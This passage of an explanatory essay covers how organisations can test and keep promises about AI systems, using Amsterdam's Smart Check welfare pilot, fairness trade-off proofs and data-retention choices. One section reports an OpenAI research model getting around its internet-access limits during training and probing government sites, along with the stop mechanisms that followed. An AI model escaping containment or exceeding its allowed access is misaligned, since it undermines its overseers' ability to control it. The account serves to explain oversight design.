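An organisation that wants to promise "never" should look for a design that makes the failure impossible, so that engineers can check the design instead of sampling its results. The housing agency's software could block any letter whose "reasons" field is empty. Reviewers can read that code and test each route by which a letter leaves the system. The agency could then promise, with some justification, that no automated refusal will go out with the reasons left blank. It would still have to sample letters to check whether the reasons are complete and correct.

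### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home without warning. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an internal tool that would take over this initial review. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. One city document projected that the tool would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back.

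MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and published their findings in June 2025. The fullest accounts are the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints the MIT Technology Review article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the analysis.

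#### The safeguards

The city had good reason to be careful. A national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

For Smart Check, the city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual factors. The model used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of the tool's effects on privacy and human rights. It also describes three human steps after a flag: one employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third decided on the application.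 Staff had training in using the tool's output without trusting it too much.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, did not. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer factors and to drop age. The city then went ahead, even though the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued", and that such a tool was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

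#### The results before the pilot

The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was close to a shadow run, except that the cases were not live.

The team had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

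| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. A system can rarely satisfy all such measures at once, so the city had to choose. It chose the second, wrong flags as a share of the whole group, because it saw needless investigation as the main harm and wanted to spread that burden evenly.

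On this measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had taken the unusual step of measuring its caseworkers in the same way, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones.

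To correct the model, the team gave less weight in training to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had deserved investigation, and more to those in which a Western applicant had. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between men and women remained. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city did not notice because it had not checked whether applicants had children. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

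Neither account describes another dry run on new applications after this correction. If there was none, the team judged its fix on the same cases that had revealed the fault.

#### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The tool was meant to flag fewer people than the old process, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, making it 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

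Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra flags. More than half of the cases used in training had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A score that marked someone as unusual in the training data was therefore probably too low a threshold for flagging ordinary applicants. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but nobody has explained the reversed bias.

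Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the tool wrongly flagged about 15% of people, close to the rate for the original model. The gap between women and men would then be about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Measuring the gap to within one point would take almost 20,000 applications, or about three years at the pilot's pace. Chance is a weaker explanation for the whole pattern, because the bias reversed for most of the groups Lighthouse Reports compared.

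The accounts also disagree about how the pilot worked. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the tool. Lighthouse Reports writes that the tool fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications when it most needed to. Continued caseworker screening would have shown whether the caseworkers' bias had also changed during those months. If it had, that might have pointed to a change in the applicants instead of a fault in the tool.

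#### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the tool was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve and test it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, ended the pilot in late November 2023. Groot Wassink later told the city council that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It could not give an exact figure because existing teams had done most of the work.

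The pilot required the tool to be unbiased and to outperform caseworkers. The published accounts give no figure for either criterion. No pilot could have shown that Smart Check was definitely not discriminating, just as no sample can prove that something never happens. The city could have set the largest gap between groups it would accept, then calculated how many applications it needed to measure a gap of that size. If the limit had been two points, a short calculation would have shown that 1,600 applications were too few. Even the extra year would have narrowed the margin of error only to about 1.6 points.

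#### What people concluded from it

The tests arguably worked. The city tried an idea, found that it failed and dropped it after 1,600 applications, while the childcare benefits scandal lasted six years. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, thought in hindsight that it had perhaps been unfortunate to start with one of the most complicated systems. He said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

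Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the model should never have reached the pilot. He argued that correcting for nationality could leave it unfair to other groups, for example migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The wider gap for parents supports this warning. He also questioned whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. A pilot could not settle that question of legitimacy, so the city needed to settle it at the desk check. The Participation Council had in effect reported a failed desk check more than a year before the pilot, but nobody had decided what kind of objection would stop the project.

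Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that by ending the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had already measured. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. This is a serious criticism of the decision, but it did not justify keeping Smart Check, which had performed no better. A stopping rule should state what will replace the system and whether the replacement must pass the same test.

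Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, objected to how the city had made its choices. The council heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work, and never voted on questions such as what counts as justified profiling. IJmker and some colleagues also asked what else the money could have bought, such as more staff to contact people in person. De Zwart suggested software that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A team comparing ideas in 2019 could have considered that software alongside Smart Check, and its mistakes would probably have done less harm.

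Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really determine discrimination "once it has already occurred". If so, careful tests reduce the number of people a system harms before someone notices, but some of the evidence will always come from people the system has already treated unfairly. They should at least be able to get the decision corrected quickly.

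The city has not fully updated its public record to reflect the result. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats almost all sensitive groups more equally.

### Measuring how long it takes to stop

Many organisations promise to stop an AI system if it becomes dangerous. They can measure whether they are able to, by timing each step:

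time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model got around the limits on its internet access during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports the company's timings. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That failure caused nearly all the delay, and a drill on a harmless job might have exposed it in advance.

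OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models. A pause also needs a rule for ending it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". TechSpot reports two conditions that were easier to check. OpenAI had to validate its fixes and complete further tests in which people or software try to defeat them. The pause ended on October 1.

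In November OpenAI described a new system for stopping jobs. Its *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI"控制室"* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that staff or monitoring software first mark a job as stopped. When the job next asks the model for output, the system checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system stores permissions briefly instead of looking them up at every request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

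With a 35-second halt, the September run would have ended less than 19 minutes after the model got out, rather than nearly three hours after. Most of those 19 minutes would have passed before the halt began, so a promise to halt a job in 35 seconds is much narrower than a promise to stop a dangerous model in that time. To shorten the delay before a halt, OpenAI lets its monitoring software pause a job without waiting for a person when the risk is high enough. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and surprise drills would test whether it holds when other systems are also failing.

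OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases (complete, evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable) "an aspirational north star". Outsiders cannot yet rely on this aim, though staff can work towards it.

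### Products and internal tools

Organisations often test internal tools less thoroughly than products because they assume any mistakes will stay within the organisation. Smart Check was an internal tool, but it could harm welfare applicants.

| | Product | Internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it affects | Customers, and the people they use it on | Staff, and often outsiders such as applicants |
| Who can refuse it | Customers, if they have an alternative | Staff, if their managers allow it |
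| Who has the logs | The maker or the customer, depending on the contract | Usually the organisation itself |
| Dependence on a supplier's model | The maker can plan for changes and warn its customers | Changes may reach staff before anyone has tested them |

If staff cannot refuse a tool, the number who use it in a pilot is very weak evidence of whether it helps them. The organisation learns more by letting them overrule the tool, recording when they do and asking why. Amsterdam's staff could reject a flag from Smart Check or send investigators an application that the tool had not flagged. Applicants had no comparable choice because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the city ran every incoming application through the tool. People who cannot refuse a tool need a quick way to contest its result instead.

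Logs are usually easier to get for an internal tool than for a product, which makes shadow runs and monitoring easier. The maker of a product may have to negotiate for logs that its customers hold, and should do so before it promises to monitor anything. Even when an organisation has the logs, outsiders may be unable to see them. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists the records of individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead wrote their own tests, which city officials ran on the real data, returning only the totals. The journalists had to trust the city to report the totals honestly, but other organisations could use the same arrangement to let outsiders check a commitment.

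Amsterdam had built its own model, so it could share several versions with the journalists. An organisation that rents a model usually cannot do that, and the supplier can change or withdraw the model. If Anthropic, for example, gave no more than the 60 days' notice it promises, a customer whose commitment depended on the retiring model would have to choose a replacement and repeat the offline evaluation, the shadow run and perhaps the pilot in that time. If those tests took six months the first time, the customer should keep a second, already tested model available, or make its commitment only for as long as the supplier guarantees the first.

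## Resolving conflicts between commitments and engineering limits

Tests sometimes show that a team can keep either of two commitments but not both. A city might promise that its fraud software will be equally reliable for every group of applicants, and also that honest applicants in every group will face the same risk of investigation. Engineers can rarely keep both promises exactly. Before anyone decides which promise to relax, the team should check that it cannot keep both.

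### Real and apparent conflicts

| Basis of the conflict | Evidence for it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A theorem whose assumptions hold for this system | Changing a commitment or an assumption |
| Measurement | Tests of every known design, none of which does best on both counts | A new design |
| The present design | Tests of one design | Another existing design, or better wording |

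Engineers often report a conflict between a commitment and an engineering limit after testing a single design. To find out whether other designs avoid the conflict, the team can compare all the designs it knows on both counts and drop any that another design matches on one and beats on the other. If only one design remains, there was no conflict. If several remain, the team has to choose among them until someone finds a better one, as Anthropic did with its misuse filters.

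*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues 10 tensions and other interactions between ethical aims, such as the tendency of more accurate systems to be harder to explain. The catalogue can help a team decide where to look for conflicts, but the team still has to test its own system. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Rodolfa and others on four public policy problems, in which making a model fairer barely reduced its accuracy.

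### A conflict that mathematics proves

The city's two promises do conflict, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a short equation that explains why. It connects four quantities, which the city can calculate for each group of applicants:

- **Base rate (p):** the share of the group's applications that really contain a serious error.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of flagged applications that contain one.
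- **False negative rate (FNR):** the share of applications with an error that the software misses.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of correct applications that the software flags.

In a group of N applicants, pN applications contain an error, and the software finds pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every PPV correct flags there are (1 − PPV) wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the number of correct applications, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

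FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates (p), their FPRs must also differ. Suppose the base rates are 40% and 20%, and the software has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 for both groups.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 400 | 200 |
| Errors found | 280 | 140 |
| All flags | 350 | 175 |
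| Wrong flags | 70 | 35 |
| Correct applications | 600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 11.7% | 4.4% |

An honest applicant in group A is therefore more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The city could equalise that risk, but doing so would make something else unequal.

| What the city keeps equal | What then differs between A and B |
|---|---|
| PPV at 80%, FNR at 30% | FPR: 11.7% and 4.4% |
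| PPV at 80%, FPR at 4.4% | FNR: 74% and 30% |
| FPR at 11.7%, FNR at 30% | PPV: 80% and 60% |

The equation settled part of a public argument about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had measured correctly. In these records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so a program with equally reliable ratings had to have unequal error rates.

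Amsterdam's welfare model had the same problem. Its published error rates imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the test data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. Because these rates differed, no adjustment could have equalised all the measures of fairness at once unless the model made no mistakes.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a similar result for software that gives each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. Among people with a score of 30%, about 30% in each group should have the predicted outcome. People who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not have it. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The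 result also applies to human judges, so replacing the software with caseworkers would not remove the conflict.

Both proofs take the base rates as given, but base rates can be biased measurements. Data on reoffending usually record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates comes from the policing. A team that meets this conflict should ask how the outcome was measured before treating the gap as a real difference between the groups.

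### How much a small tolerance helps

Few organisations need to promise exact equality. If the city allows a gap of five percentage points on each measure, the conflict in the example disappears:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| FNR | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| FPR | 9.5% | 5.3% |

Bell and colleagues explored how often this is possible. They began with three measures: FPR, FNR and overall accuracy. For a tolerance of *t* and a difference of *d* between the base rates, the share of all possible combinations of error rates that stay within the tolerance is:

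4t/d − 4t²/d²

When base rates differ by 20 points, a tolerance of one point leaves 19% of combinations available, and a tolerance of five points leaves 75%. However, many of these combinations describe useless software, such as a program that is wrong 90% of the time for everyone.

They then replaced accuracy with PPV, which matters more to an office that can investigate only a limited number of cases. They used real data from five sources, including Ukrainian school examinations and Taiwanese loans. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, a computer searched for a set of people to select that met all three measures within a small tolerance. It found one for 29 combinations. The search was more likely to succeed when base rates were close to each other or near 50%, and when the office selected fewer people. One failure was on German examination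 results, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the computer selected people using their actual outcomes, which a real model would have to predict. The experiment shows that acceptable selections exist, but Bell and colleagues acknowledge that how to find a model that makes them is still an open problem.

The result does not contradict the proofs, because a tolerance of five points is far from zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. Five points may also be too generous, since in the table above an honest applicant in group A is still 1.8 times as likely as one in group B to face an investigation. When the rates are low, the city should limit the ratio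 between them as well as the gap, and publish both limits with the promise.

### Seven ways to settle a conflict

If the conflict survives these checks, the organisation has to settle it somehow. The usual methods rest on different assumptions.

| Method | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | A better design exists, and there is time to find it | The new design may bring a new harm |
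| Minimum thresholds, then optimisation | People can agree on how much of each value is enough | Sometimes no design passes |
| Strict order of priority | One value matters more in every case | It can sacrifice a great deal of one value for a trace of another |
| Weighted scoring | All the values fit on one scale | The result depends on weights that nobody can check |
| Narrowing the use | The conflict is confined to some users or cases | Those left out may need the system most |
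| Deliberation with those affected | They can take part on fair terms | Powerful parties may dominate, or nobody may agree |
| Not building | The present arrangement is tolerable | Its harms continue |

Redesign is worth trying first because, if it works, nobody has to lose. Van de Poel distinguishes two versions. In "innovation", engineers look for a design that does not exist yet. In "respecification", the team returns to the values and looks for another reasonable way to turn them into requirements. Respecification can take much less work. The housing agency that had promised both to delete applications immediately and to explain its refusals needed only to set a later deletion date.

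If the city used thresholds, it might accept only software that wrongly flags at most 10% of honest applicants in either group and whose flags are right at least 75% of the time. Among the versions that pass, it would choose the one that finds the most errors. The city should set the thresholds before it sees the results, as it would with a stopping rule.

In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) describe the crudest way to set priorities: a team picks the value that matters most to it, or costs least, and drops the others. They consider this close to ethics washing because nobody weighs the risks and benefits. A strict order makes more sense when one of the values is a legal right. Even then, "privacy first" would favour a system that exposes one fewer record a year over one that stops a thousand more frauds.

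In weighted scoring, the team scores each design on each value, multiplies the scores by weights that add up to one, and chooses the design with the highest total. Sanderson and colleagues point out that both the scores and the weights can be subjective, and that there is no obvious way to put an exact number on how egalitarian a system is. A team that uses this method should at least try several sets of weights to see whether the winning design changes. If it keeps changing, the team is in effect choosing the design when it picks the weights.

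Deliberation can succeed without agreement on values. Van de Poel describes an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same design requirements for different reasons. Negotiation is riskier, because a compromise may reflect what powerful parties want and ignore marginalised groups or future generations. One technique is to leave out features that even a few people strongly oppose and include those that nearly everyone wants. However, Amsterdam's Participation Council strongly opposed all of Smart Check, so there was no single feature to remove.

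Whatever method an organisation uses, it can check the result against six conditions that Sanderson and colleagues take from medical ethics. A decision to override one value for the sake of another is acceptable only if:

- the reasons for the favoured value are stronger;
- overriding the other value has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose;
- no morally better alternative exists;
- the organisation overrides the value as little as it can;
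- it minimises the harm that results;
- it treats the people affected impartially.

Two honest teams can still reach different answers, because one may judge reasons by the total benefit and the other by the benefit to the people who are worst off. AI development lacks the long professional tradition that narrows such differences in medicine.

### When the values share no scale

Some of these methods fail when the values are too different to measure in a common unit. A bank can compare two login systems by the number of frauds each prevents, but it has no natural unit for comparing prevented frauds with the privacy customers lose when they have to submit an image of their face.

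*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies the philosopher Ruth Chang's work to such cases. Chang says that two options are "on a par" if they matter to a similar degree but neither is better and they are not equal. A small improvement to one option can help to tell parity from equality. If the two login systems were exactly equal, making one slightly cheaper should settle the matter, so if people still cannot choose, the systems were probably never equal.

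On a rival view, one option is always better, and people hesitate because they lack information. Some AI safety researchers therefore hope that a machine could learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour. Dobbe and colleagues object that behaviour is often hard to observe, and that observing it closely enough may itself be surveillance. For a team with a deadline, the two views differ on whether more research could settle the choice. If another month of user studies would probably change the decision, the team should run them. If the team can already predict that people will remain divided, more data will mostly delay the choice.

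Chang's theory concerns a person choosing for themselves. When an organisation chooses, different people gain and lose, so Dobbe and colleagues treat the choice as political. They want developers to give the people affected a way to object while the design can still change, and to keep the option of not designing the system if no consensus emerges. Instead of choosing for everyone, the bank might also let each customer choose between voice alone and voice with a face image. Individual choice would not work for misuse detection, because the people with most to hide would opt out.

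### Keeping logs to catch misuse, or deleting them for privacy

Some business customers arrange "zero data retention" with an AI company, under which the company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. A hospital may need this to keep its promises to patients. But an attacker can split a plan into requests that each look harmless, and the company may see the pattern only if it can compare them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* explains that stopping sophisticated misuse can require investigating patterns "across many users and interactions".

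Deleting logs is technically simple, unlike removing data from a trained model. The difficulty is that the company can detect less afterwards. Suppose it tests three policies, with the following invented results.

| Logs kept for | Misuse campaigns detected | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 40% | 100 |
| 7 days | 70% | 77 |
| 30 days | 90% | 0 |

The company will choose zero days of retention if it gives privacy strict priority, and 30 days if it gives detection strict priority. If it requires at least 60% detection and then minimises retention, it will choose seven days. Weighted scoring can produce any of the three. With a weight of 20% on privacy, 30 days scores highest, by 72.0 points to 71.3. At 50%, seven days scores highest, and at 70%, zero days does. The privacy score is also calculated as if each extra day does the same harm, although a customer who is legally barred from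 sharing any data may see little difference between seven days and 30.

#### What Anthropic did

In the roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Staff sent the report to leadership on March 29, 2026. On April 2, Anthropic said that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal or announce that it would not. On May 5 it announced that it would not, saying that other internal processes would create enough pressure to act. It added that it was starting a major project on retention for some future models and would explain its thinking publicly.

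The new rule took effect on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days for its "Mythos-class" models and later models with similar capabilities. Anthropic says it then deletes them automatically unless it needs them for a safety investigation or is legally required to keep them. Customers with zero retention could keep using older models on their existing terms.

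Anthropic kept the privacy commitment for models it considered less dangerous and withdrew it for the strongest ones. This limited the loss of privacy, but it hurt customers who wanted the best models and could not let another company hold their data.

They objected, and within three months both leading companies had described redesigns. On August 19, OpenAI said it was testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The next day, The Stack reports, an Anthropic staff member wrote that the company had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the data in infrastructure the customer owns, where Anthropic's automated tools monitor it.

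CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presents this as a reversal, but Anthropic describes a smaller change. It says the 30-day policy remains the standard, and that customers with strict privacy duties can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under a programme that it is phasing in from autumn 2026. Anthropic has also told some organisations that they may use Fable with zero retention. For most customers who join the programme, the main change is that they, rather than Anthropic, hold the logs.

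These redesigns suggest that the conflict in June came partly from Anthropic's design at the time. Tests would have to show how much. If the new systems detect less misuse than logs held by Anthropic, some of the conflict remains; otherwise, it came entirely from the old design. An obvious case to test is a customer who is also the attacker, since that customer would control the storage that holds the evidence.

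The redesigns also affect the six conditions. In June, Anthropic could argue that no better alternative was ready. Once customer-held storage works, Anthropic can no longer use that argument to justify holding the same data for customers who would rather store it themselves. Consulting more than 100 customers is a serious effort, but it leaves out affected people who aren't customers, such as patients whose details appear in a hospital's prompts and possible victims of an attack that better logs would have exposed.

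#### Apple's scanning plan

Apple had tried a redesign of this kind five years earlier. In August 2021 it announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photographs that people stored in iCloud. Before uploading a photograph, the phone would compare its digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple would learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30, and a person would then review those images. The company hoped to find abuse images this way without inspecting everyone else's photographs on its servers.

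Many security researchers and civil liberties groups opposed the plan, mainly because they feared that once every phone could check photographs against a secret list, a government could press Apple to add political images to the list. Apple said it would refuse, but critics replied that a company's policy is weaker protection than a phone that cannot scan. Researchers also soon produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced an option to encrypt iCloud photographs so that Apple could not read them.

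Apple's engineers had reduced one privacy harm, the inspection of innocent people's photographs, but created another, because a person's own phone would search for evidence against them. Apple eventually chose not to build the system. Child protection groups criticised that decision because abuse images the system might have found would stay hidden. Some of the harm from the decision fell on the victims in those images.

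The same question applies to automated monitoring of AI use. Customers may hold the data, but the AI company decides what the monitoring software looks for. A customer should ask who can change those criteria, whether the company will tell it about changes, and whether anyone outside the company can inspect them.

### Finding contradictions in advance

An organisation can find conflicts between its commitments before its customers do. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for contradictions in a model specification, the document in which an AI company describes how its models should behave.

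The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values, along with versions that leaned towards one or the other. One request asked for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to cloud computing would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests.

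Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (strong opposition) to 6 (strong support). The researchers measured disagreement by how widely the scores spread (their standard deviation). In a varied subset of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

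Models trained on a clear rule should give similar answers, so disagreement between them may point to a fault in the rule. To test this, the researchers checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed public one they found. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
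|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most useful. If five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies every rule. In one case, giving the requested information broke a safety rule, and refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions".

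Other cases exposed vague wording. The judges disagreed about a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. One judge accepted it because it contained no false statements, while another held that leaving out established science was inaccurate. For some other requests, every answer passed, although some answers were much more helpful than others. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself.

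The figures depend heavily on the judges. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. For the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when a majority of judges had to object, but 49.4% when one objection was enough. Models may also fail together because their training went wrong, even where the rule is clear. Three of the five researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the document they tested belonged to a competitor. The study is therefore better evidence that the method finds doubtful passages than of how many contradictions the specification contained.

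A housing agency could use the same method without any AI. It could list its promises, write a difficult case for each pair, and ask five officers to decide the cases separately. If the officers disagree, the wording is probably unclear. If every possible decision in a case breaks a promise, the promises conflict, and the agency can reword them before an applicant relies on them.

### What a decision record should contain

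An organisation that has settled a conflict should write down how it did so. Sanderson and colleagues recommend recording the justification for each trade-off, so that people can hold the decision-makers to account and later projects can learn from it. A record of the invented choice about logs might read as follows.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The conflict | Deleting all logs at once prevents us from detecting misuse spread over several conversations. |
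| Evidence that it is real | We tested three retention periods in May. This is a measured conflict, not a proved one. |
| Options rejected | 0 days detects too little. 30 days exposes more data than we need. Withholding the model would deny it to all customers. |
| Method | At least 60% detection, then the shortest retention. We set the threshold before the tests. |
| Decision | Keep logs for 7 days, for the strongest model only. Signed by a named person with authority to decide. |
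| Who loses | Customers who may not share data lose access to this model. People named in prompts face a risk of leaks for 7 days. Victims of the 30% of campaigns we miss go unprotected. |
| What we do for them | Older models stay available with no logs. Only named investigators can open the logs, and we record each time they do. |
| Objections | The privacy team wanted 3 days. Its reasons are attached. |
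| When we reopen it | In six months, or sooner after a leak, if detection falls below 60%, or if a tested design lets customers hold the logs. |

Teams are most likely to leave out who loses from a decision, because that entry is uncomfortable to write and the people affected are often absent. The entry should name groups and, where possible, give numbers. "Some impact on privacy" is too vague, because it would describe all three retention periods equally well. Anthropic's roadmap is more open than most corporate records, since it gives dates and records changes of plan, but its entries on retention do not list the options the company considered or who would lose under each.

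The record of a decision should include objections that did not change it. If the privacy team's objection later proves correct, whoever reopens the decision can start from the team's argument.

A decision needs a set date for reopening because people may not notice a gradual change. Some events should also reopen it, including changes in what people value. Van de Poel notes that a new value can emerge, an old one can become relevant to a technology for the first time, and people can change their minds about how much a value matters, what it means or what it requires. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made people nearby feel watched even when it was not recording. A team that had defined privacy as control over recorded data would have found nothing wrong in its logs. It would have learned of the problem only from complaints, so the people affected should also be able to ask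 for a decision to be reopened.

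## What technical staff should decide, and what they should not

An organisation has to choose who signs each decision record. Engineers usually know the most about the system, but they may know no more than anyone else about how much privacy a patient should give up or how many faulty letters an applicant should put up with. Managers who promise to "involve the engineers" could mean any of four roles, which carry very different amounts of power.

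### Four roles

| Role | What technical staff do | Example at the housing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying facts | Answer questions about the system | They report that the log stops at the first failed rule |
| Being consulted | Comment on a draft promise, including its ethics, and get a reply | They object that the promise ignores applicants who need an interpreter, and leadership answers |
| Holding a veto on claims of feasibility | Block any statement that the organisation can do something until evidence supports it | The agency may not promise "every reason" while the log is incomplete |
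| Deciding on values | Choose what to aim for and who bears the cost | They set the threshold at 98%, and so accept one faulty letter in 50 |

The veto applies to a claim, not to a project. If the log is incomplete, the agency's leaders can't tell applicants that the letters will be complete, but they can pay for a better log, promise less or promise nothing.

Technical expertise does not justify letting engineers decide questions of value. An engineer who can measure how often letters are wrong has no special knowledge of how many wrong letters are acceptable. The applicants have a stronger claim to a say, and someone accountable to them should decide.

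Still, engineers make some value choices whatever the rules are. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that developers usually have the greatest influence on a product's ethics when they turn a task into working software. In its example, a team has to keep birds off a property, and a net, a loud noise or a poison would work. An organisation cannot list such choices in advance, but it can ask engineers to report any that change whom the system might harm.

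### The case for asking before promising

The argument for involving technical staff early has three premises:

1. Whether an organisation can keep a promise about an AI system depends on facts about that system.
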